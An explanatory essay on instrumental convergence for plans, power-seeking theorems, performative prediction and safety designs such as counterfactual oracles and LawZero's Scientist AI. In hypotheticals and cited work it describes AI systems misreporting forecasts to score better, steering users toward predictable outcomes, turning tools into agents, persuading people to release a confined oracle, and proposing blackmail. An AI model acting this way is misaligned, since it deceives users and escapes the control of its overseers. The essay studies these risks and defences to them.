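In 2023 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a claim about dangerous plans that doesn't involve an agent. He considered a plan drawn at random from all the plans that could be written down, with short plans more likely than long ones. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve some extraordinary technological feat, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain as software. Bensinger thought that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everybody, and he described this as instrumental convergence for plans.

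*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation between the LessWrong writer Raemon and John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans don't work, and most of the ones that work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because a plan needs to meet only a few conditions to be effective but a great many to respect everything that people value. No one in this thought experiment chooses a plan or acts on one. An oracle that finds a plan on this list would probably return a dangerous one, even if its designers had made it honest.

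Raemon considers the obvious precaution of reading the plans and rejecting the bad ones. This would work if about half the plans were reasonable, which Wentworth suspects is what most people imagine. If only one in a billion is reasonable, the reader has to get through a huge number of plans without ever mistaking a bad one for a good one.

A commenter objected that this argument reads the same if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a grandmaster at chess", yet chess programs exist and have harmed nobody. The commenter guessed that the argument also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in pure mathematics, but accepted that it might hold for taking over the galaxy. One reply in the thread to the question of why curing cancer would be dangerous when chess is not was that chess and mathematics are isolated from the rest of the world, while founding a large company is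 not. This seems right, but it makes the danger depend on which actions a plan may contain. Another commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, without restricting it to moves on the board. The oracle advises the user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, because the grandmaster had an affair there and will lose on purpose to keep it secret.

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes one way such a search could go wrong. It argues that a good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, which include the AI. For almost any goal, then, the best plan a clever tool can find may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without saying so, for example by copying the tool's software into another program, or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. This requires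 a search wide enough to include plans that use the AI itself, but the tool doesn't have to want anything, despite the title.

One reader objected that a tool told to do something "and stop" would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that the tool can stop after suggesting its plan, and the plan can still involve creating an agent. The same reader pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. But Google Maps searches only over roads, whereas a language model can suggest anything that can be put into words.

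*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, applies the idea to a language model. The model's owner has good reasons to consider it safe, since it only predicts text, has no wishes or memory, and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short script that calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for each idea to get code to carry that idea out, and runs whatever comes back.

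The model wrote the script without any hidden motive. It had been trained to give good answers, its training data described language models writing code, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed, or ordered a great many paperclips. In the worst case, the calls might have begun to write improved versions of the script and grown into a large system of programs that pursued paperclips, although no part of it wanted any.

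The first step of the story is realistic. AutoGPT, built about a year later, worked in much the same way and usually got stuck. The script in the story would do no better, because it misspells the variable name that holds each idea, so its prompts for code would leave out the idea to implement. The rest of the story requires a model much better than its owner at this kind of work, and an owner who runs code without understanding it. Veedrac claims more generally that a strong enough optimiser makes dangerous things achievable whatever form its answers take. For example, if the owner forbids the model to call itself, its next suggestion is to use a different model.

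### Turner's reply on how systems select plans

In January 2026 Turner, who had written his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, argued that people were using the term for two claims. The first, for which he kept the name, is that most goals favour similar actions. The second, which he called success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that would achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

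Turner then argued that the second claim isn't a fact about the world alone, though its supporters had said it was. Describing what most successful plans are like requires assigning each plan a probability. Bensinger weighted plans by their length, but that is an assumption about how an AI picks plans, and nobody builds an AI that picks them this way. The world does determine the alignment tax, which is the success given up by restricting a system to safe plans. Whether a system gives up that success depends on how it selects plans.

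Suppose a task has ten possible plans. Eight are unsafe and each succeeds with probability 0.9, and two are safe and each succeeds with probability 0.8. Every row of this table uses the same plans and probabilities.

| How the system picks a plan | Chance of success | Share of successes that come from an unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one of the ten at random | 0.88 | 82% |
| Takes a plan with the highest chance of success | 0.90 | 100% |
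| Discards unsafe plans, then takes the best of the rest | 0.80 | 0% |
| Draws at random, but puts 95% of the weight on the two safe plans | 0.805 | 6% |

The 82 per cent is 8 × 0.9 divided by (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8), and the 6 per cent is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8). The alignment tax is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If there were eight million unsafe plans instead of eight, the first share would rise to almost 100 per cent and the other three would not change.

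That supports Turner, but the last two rows rest on assumptions that are hard to meet. One is his stipulation that the safety filter makes no mistakes. A filter that misses one unsafe plan in a hundred will usually catch all of them if there are eight, but if there are eight million it will let through about 80,000, and a system that then picks the plan most likely to succeed will pick one of those. The other assumption, that 95 per cent of the weight falls on two plans out of eight million, requires a very good idea of which two they are.

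A commenter on Turner's essay made a related objection. If two containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, somebody who closes the door will never find more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are so uneven. (This requires a large number of particles. With only ten, one side has more than 55 per cent of them about three times in four.) Somebody who tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments could in principle get a more uneven split, but the explanation is still a good one. In the same way, if most programs that would produce a mind-uploading device also kill everyone, this may be a good first explanation of why a particular AI's attempt would go badly, even though a better way of choosing programs exists in principle.

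The commenter claimed only that Turner had not shown that AI is unlike the gas. Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way of choosing among them, and that how much the choice matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. He also allowed that a weaker claim might be true: training a system hard for success will by default make it choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many. Bostrom had said much the same about computer search in general.

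Unlike the gas, language models don't draw their plans evenly from everything that could be written. They are trained on human writing, in which people cure diseases by running clinical trials and not by seizing the world's laboratories, and this makes plans that people would recognise as normal more likely. Thorstad reports a small test of this. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already dated by then, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked if it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up its research, a scenario that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model is unlikely to produce one plan that any reader would reject. It is much weaker evidence about plans whose dangers are hard to see, or about tasks so far beyond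 human ability that the training text contains no examples.

### Whether agents with random goals would seek power

Even for agents, philosophers have found the original thesis harder to establish than Bostrom's wording suggests. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, with no bias towards any outcome. If Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. This is because she values a gamble as an average over its possible outcomes, which tends to fall in the middle, so a sure outcome is more often the best option and also more often the worst. The effect is limited, since she still has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one of three options.

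Gallow also considers series of choices, because one-off choices are a poor test of a thesis about getting into a better position for later. In these, Sia tends to protect her present desires and to favour acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement. If she is a very disruptive agent, her survival may even leave more to chance than her death. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which casts doubt on the tendency to protect present desires.

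*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) comes closer to Bostrom's view. Tarsney also gives an agent random goals, and he measures its power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. The agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. Survival is roughly such a position, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so bring about whatever would have happened after its destruction. Gallow's Sia may also care how an outcome came about, so for her, living and doing nothing need not be the same as being dead. This explains at least part of the difference between the two results.

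But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. A version of his example has four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its chance of being satisfied is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3. So ranking one position as more powerful would not let an observer predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

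Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent has reason to seek that power whatever its goal, with few exceptions, unless seeking it means giving up a lot or the agent can already expect to do well without it. He thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a world of many rivals, where no agent has a good chance of gaining that much power.

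An agent can also find something useful without going after it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't generally obliterate all their competitors.

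Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether extreme resources would be useful. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Acquiring vast resources may well serve most goals better than acquiring none, but an agent will rarely face that choice, and vast resources often serve a goal no better than moderate ones. Somebody who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. A strict maximiser might disagree and spend the million on a second buyer in case the first one fails. Sharadin suspects that such reasons, where they exist, are very weak, but a weak reason is enough for an agent that has no other goal to weigh against it.

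Thorstad's most damaging objection concerns how outcomes are counted. In the example with the two doors, suppose the first door leads to ten rooms that differ only in the colour of their walls. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now behind that door, so most rankings favour it. Thorstad makes the same change to Turner's model by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can't return. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If real agents would favour it too, there is an easy remedy for the danger. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether agents would avoid shutdown.

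Thorstad's earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) objected that the theorems leave out almost everything about the people who design AI systems. Designers don't choose rewards at random. They may choose badly, but the claim that they will needs its own argument, which a theorem about permuted rewards doesn't provide. Tarsney accepts this limit and says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

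None of this work suggests that a system without goals would seek power. Tarsney excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because they have in effect no final goals and hardly count as agents. He also notes that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own. Gallow asks why an intelligent system should need desires at all, since it might play chess or direct air traffic without wanting to, but then sets the question aside. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models pick up goals in training.

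### Plans, labels and probabilities

For a system that outputs plans, then, the original thesis matters only if the system has a goal, but the danger from selection remains. It grows with the number of plans the system compares and the weight it gives to success. Suppose a developer has the generator whose plans are safe 95 per cent of the time write several plans, and keeps the one most likely to succeed. Because unsafe plans succeed more often, the developer will keep an unsafe plan if the batch contains one. The chance of this is 5 per cent with one plan, about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten, and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. The model is the same in each case and has no goal. Rewarding successful plans in training also pushes a model towards unsafe plans.

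The developer could avoid this by scoring the plans for safety as well as success, and by comparing fewer of them when the safety score is unreliable. Limiting what the plans may contain would also help. A chess program can search through millions of moves safely because none of them involves anything outside the game.

A system that outputs only labels can't write out a dangerous plan. The shop's email labeller picks from "refund", "delivery" and "other", so it can't propose to acquire resources, however strongly its developers train it for accuracy. It can still be wrong, and the script behind it can still pay out money, but neither kind of convergence is involved. That would change if a program repeatedly asked a classifier which of several actions to take next, because the program could assemble a plan from the one-word answers.

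The same applies to probabilities. If training has given a forecaster no goal of its own, which a recent safety proof tries to guarantee under certain conditions, it has no reason to prefer one plan to another, but its user may. A user who asks how likely each of the ten plans is to succeed will correctly be told 0.9 for eight unsafe plans and 0.8 for the other two, and if they choose the highest number, they will pick an unsafe plan. A user who also asks how likely each plan is to do serious harm can discard the unsafe ones first, if the forecasts of harm are as good as the forecasts of success.

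## Theory on predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster that has no goals and proposes no plans can still affect events, because people act on forecasts. If a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the term "performative" for predictions that influence their own target.

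Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling, which can be useful. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Other forecasts are self-defeating. If a prediction market makes a candidate's victory look inevitable, the candidate's supporters may not vote, according to *Price as Focal Point* (2026).

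Sometimes no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half. If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, a forecast above one half leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. More often, several forecasts would be right, and then it matters how a system arrives at one of them.

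### Stable and optimal forecasts

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 if the announced forecast of failure is below 0.3. If the forecast is 0.3 or higher, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 would both be accurate once announced.

A common way to score a forecast is to count a failure as 1 and survival as 0, and square the difference between the forecast and the result. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second comes from the randomness of the event, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. The table gives the expected error of each forecast in each of the two situations.

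| What the customers have heard | Error of the forecast 0.05 | Error of the forecast 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, so the bank fails with probability 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.9311 |
| 0.99, so the bank fails with probability 0.99 | 0.8935 | 0.0099 |

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a predictive model can be best. They write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases Z that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case.

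- A model θ₀ is performatively stable if θ₀ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ₀).
- A model θ₀ is performatively optimal if θ₀ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The formulas differ only in the last symbol. θ₀ is stable if no other model better predicts the world that θ₀ has produced. In the table, this means comparing the two errors within each row, and both forecasts are stable. Optimality instead compares each model's error in the world that it produces. Those errors are 0.0475 and 0.0099, so only the forecast of 0.99 is optimal.

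When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected error may not match the true probability. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the probability of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The only accurate forecast is 0.75, which has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 raises the true probability to about 0.77 and has an expected squared error of only about 0.183. Exaggerating adds a little error, but it also makes the coin easier to predict, which reduces the error by more.

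### Where selection enters

Suppose a developer wants to pick the most accurate forecaster of bank failures from a large collection. The developer first tests the forecasters on old records, from a time when nobody published forecasts and 5 per cent of banks failed. A forecaster that always gives a failure probability of 0.05 easily beats one that always gives 0.99, because both are scored on the same banks.

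The developer then runs a live test, in which each forecaster publishes its forecast for a different bank. The bank with the alarming forecast fails in 99 cases out of 100. When it does, that forecast has an error of 0.0001, while the calm one has an error of at least 0.0025 whether or not its own bank fails. The developer keeps the forecaster with the lower error and uses it for every bank in the country.

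The winning forecaster could be a single stored number, which can't intend anything, and the developer only wanted accuracy. The harm comes from selecting forecasters for accuracy when their forecasts help cause the outcomes they are scored on.

This selection favours predictable outcomes, which are not necessarily bad. If a panic made the bank fail with probability 0.9 instead of 0.99, an accurate forecast of failure would have an expected error of 0.09, and the calm forecaster would usually win a long live test. Very capable systems are a worry because many disasters are highly predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme example that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

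Ordinary retraining doesn't make this comparison. A developer who publishes a forecast of 0.2, sees 5 per cent of the banks fail and fits the model to the results will get a forecast of 0.05, which further retraining won't change. Starting from 0.4, the same procedure leads to 0.99 and stays there. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the world doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. The bank's customers react too strongly to meet the last condition, so the outcome depends on the initial forecast.

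Hudson lists several ways selection could enter unintentionally. A model might search through possible forecasts internally and pick the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence when people begin to use it. Companies might compete on live accuracy. Developers might use population-based training, which trains many models side by side and replaces the weakest with copies of the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) reports that this kind of training can bring out an incentive to change the data in a learner that previously behaved as if it had no such incentive.

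*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether a language model chooses futures that are easy to predict. The experimenter tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The experimenter then asks again, but tells the model that people will ignore its answer. If the model tends to predict simple experiments only in the first case, it is probably choosing them because their results are easy to predict.

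### Accurate models that harm patients

A stable forecast can cause harm even without selection. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

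An invented example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose it has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treated everybody, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but without it only 20 of the second group survive. Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

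Checking the model's calibration, by comparing predicted with actual survival rates, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the retrained model will correctly predict 20 per cent and the same patients will still go untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

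Monitoring can also mislead in the other direction. If a model identifies high-risk patients for an effective treatment that nobody received before, those patients will do better than predicted. The model's AUC then falls, and the hospital may withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

The proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful models still raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Neither the proofs nor the simulations measure harm to actual patients, though doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to spare patients with poor prospects from aggressive treatment. Performative effects can be hard to detect in much more general settings too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find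 predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions no efficient test could distinguish from the actual outcomes.

### How far a search ranking moves clicks

Researchers have to vary an output at random to measure how strongly it changes behaviour. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this for web search with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed. For each search, the extension either left the results page alone or made a small change, such as swapping the first two results. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

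The first result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down to second. Moving it to third reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with advertisements and shopping boxes, the combined effect of these additions and a drop of one place was to reduce its clicks by 66 per cent. *Performative Power* (2022) derives a smaller effect from earlier data on search advertising, where an advert received about 21 per cent more clicks in the top slot than in the second.

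In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the top result got the most clicks on average. A search engine that checked its ranking against clicks would therefore find support for several different rankings. But Google's order was not arbitrary, since its first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did when moved there.

The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment is good evidence that people's choices follow a tool's output even when they notice nothing unusual. It didn't test whether Google's training takes advantage of this.

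### When everyone follows the same route planner

A route planner such as Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, can make every driver late even if it gives each of them correct advice. The standard example is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down.

Suppose 4,000 people drive from a suburb to a city every morning. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and continues on a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each route takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A short lane connects the two narrow roads, and the few drivers who know about it use both narrow roads and get to work in 40 minutes.

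A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, less than the motorway's 45. If everyone installs a route planner that includes the lane, the planner therefore sends them all along both narrow roads, and the trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85, so the planner's advice is right for each driver and its predicted times are accurate. The forecast is stable, even though every trip takes 15 minutes longer than before.

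The planner's designers could restore the 65-minute trip by leaving out the lane, but that would hide a 40-minute route from a user who asked for the fastest one. The effect also depends on the amount of traffic. With only 1,000 drivers, the lane would shorten the trip from 50 minutes to 20.

Giving every driver the same advice can also make that advice wrong. If the lane is closed and the planner sends all 4,000 drivers south because the northern route is a minute slower, the southern route will take 85 minutes. The designers can avoid this by spreading drivers over both routes, but testing the advice on one driver at a time would not reveal the problem. We can't tell from this arithmetic how often real route planners make traffic worse.

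### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

When forecasts can influence the outcomes used to score them, one remedy is to score only the forecasts that had no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a "counterfactual oracle" that works this way. They assumed, pessimistically, that the oracle has the goal of escaping its confinement and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

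With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the event and scores the answer against the result. In all other cases, the oracle is shut down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is I × S, where S is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it can't gain by manipulating them and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

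This works well for the bank. If the bank would fail with probability 0.05 when customers hear no prediction, the oracle predicts 0.05, and the prediction remains accurate after publication. In general, though, publishing a prediction can make it inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6 and the company then makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

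Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since its reader is never in the situation it assumes. This is a serious drawback for an investor but may be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out false because somebody acted on them.

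The design also limits what people can ask. An automatic process has to be able to check the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. When an answer is hidden, people also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred.

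A less demanding version is to ask a predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes this for the Scientist AI, but warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid. The paper also suggests running a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the answer would do harm.

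Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to hide a persuasive message in its answer, but it wouldn't save the bank, since an oracle that could answer only "0.05" or "0.99" could still cause a panic. They acknowledge that the design works worst for questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

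### Why better scoring rules are hard to find

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Squared error is proper, and so is the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models. But the proofs assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They found that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to the forecast, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

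A partial solution exists for events with two outcomes. If the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as the designer wants. But such rules reward accuracy very unevenly, and an error near a probability of 2/3 may lower the score vastly more than the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness to accuracy. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecast that scored highest under squared error was on average a straight-line distance of 0.1 from the probabilities it brought about.

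Another approach is to ask for separate forecasts for each action people might take. In the Covid example, the forecaster would report the probability of many cases with distancing and the probability without it, and both reports can be right. But this creates an incentive to misreport. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for the better action, below the other's 0.25, the user picks the worse one and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the user never tries the better action.

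Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can't solve this problem in general, and propose two alternatives. A developer who knows what the user wants can reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the user. Alternatively, the developer can estimate the unavoidable randomness, p(1 − p), and subtract it from the error. For the bank, both accurate forecasts would then score zero, so a live test would no longer favour failure, but it wouldn't favour survival either. The estimate also requires at least two results under the same conditions, which are hard to get with only one bank.

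Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each scored relative to the others. If a forecaster steers the user to a more predictable action, its rivals' scores rise as well, so it gains nothing. Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained the ordinary way learned to steer the user towards predictable actions and became less accurate about the others, while competing models stayed accurate and served the user better. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real ones would not.

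A developer can also avoid rewarding a model for influencing what it predicts by keeping the results of published forecasts out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method and calls it consequence-invariant training.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig instead sees the danger in letting an oracle choose among several answers that would each come true if announced. Influence itself is not a fault, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the oracle announced it. By picking one, the oracle makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make.

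Heitzig therefore has the oracle use a fixed rule to determine a set of probabilities to report. The rule starts with the probability of success if the oracle gave no answer. It adds the probability that would result from announcing that number, then repeats this step for every answer that the growing set allows until no new probabilities appear. For the bank, the rule starts at 0.05 and stops there. If the startup would succeed with probability 0.4 without a forecast, repeated announcements lower the probability towards 0.1. The simplest version of the rule then gives the range from 0.1 to 0.4, provided that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing the single numbers in it would.

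That answer leaves out 0.9, which would also have been accurate. A variant that includes every accurate forecast gives 0.1 to 0.9 for the startup and 0.05 to 0.99 for the bank, ranges so wide that they give the customers almost no information. The designer has to choose between the two versions in advance. Both versions also need good estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, and only the published answer is tested against events.

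## A formal safety argument for an AI that only predicts

LawZero's Scientist AI programme is the most developed attempt to build a highly capable system without goals. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the two main stages of training today's language models, imitating human writing and training by reward, can both produce goals nobody specified. Imitation can reproduce human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for winning people's approval may hide things from them.

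In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described a non-agentic alternative without using equations. The system has a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, and a second part, which answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. If a theory with probability 0.7 gives a drug a 0.9 chance of working, and the only other theory gives it a 0.2 chance, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The paper lists three uses for the system: helping scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

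In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added the mathematics for the Predictor, the component that gives the probabilities. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with a dangerous hidden agenda.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, software rewrites every source as one of two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Anything else becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim on a Flat Earth Society page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record contains only the true statement that this claim appeared on the society's page in 2025.

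The Predictor must separately estimate the probability that the claim itself is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the product is safe, and companies call their products safe 98 per cent of the time when they are and 90 per cent of the time when they aren't. The company's statement then raises the probability only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 0.52. If a laboratory then finds a fault that occurs in 60 per cent of unsafe products and 5 per cent of safe ones, the probability falls to about 0.08.

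A model trained to imitate text would become more likely to generate the claim that the product is safe each time the company's slogan appeared in its training data. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet full of flat-Earth pages. After the rewriting, the Predictor would mainly learn from those pages about the people who write them.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting software must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all records will be claims, so the Predictor will see few labelled facts about subjects such as politics or medicine. It might then learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "most sources would say X". To prevent this, the training method makes the Predictor consider whether X is true every time it explains why somebody claimed X. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to settle on the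 real facts, because one fact can explain many reports in different languages and contexts, but they treat this as a premise for experiments to check. A mistake that nearly everybody shares would explain those reports just as well, unless some measurement contradicts it.

### Training towards a fixed answer

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating an initial set of beliefs on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write it as

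P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the fixed dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the beliefs held before seeing any data. The prior covers a huge range of causal models of the world and might favour those with short descriptions. Once somebody has chosen the prior and the data, every question has one correct answer, P_n(y | x), which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about the future. The Predictor, Q, is a neural network whose training loss is zero only if it gives exactly these answers.

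Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports something close to this posterior. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be incomplete or the prior may be poor.

No computer could calculate the posterior exactly. For hard questions, a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes sets of intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets. The Explainer can propose nonsense without doing much harm, provided the Predictor assigns it an accurate probability.

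### Consequence-invariance

Training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out saving several versions of the Predictor during training and keeping the one whose published forecasts turned out best. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. Results observed after release can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

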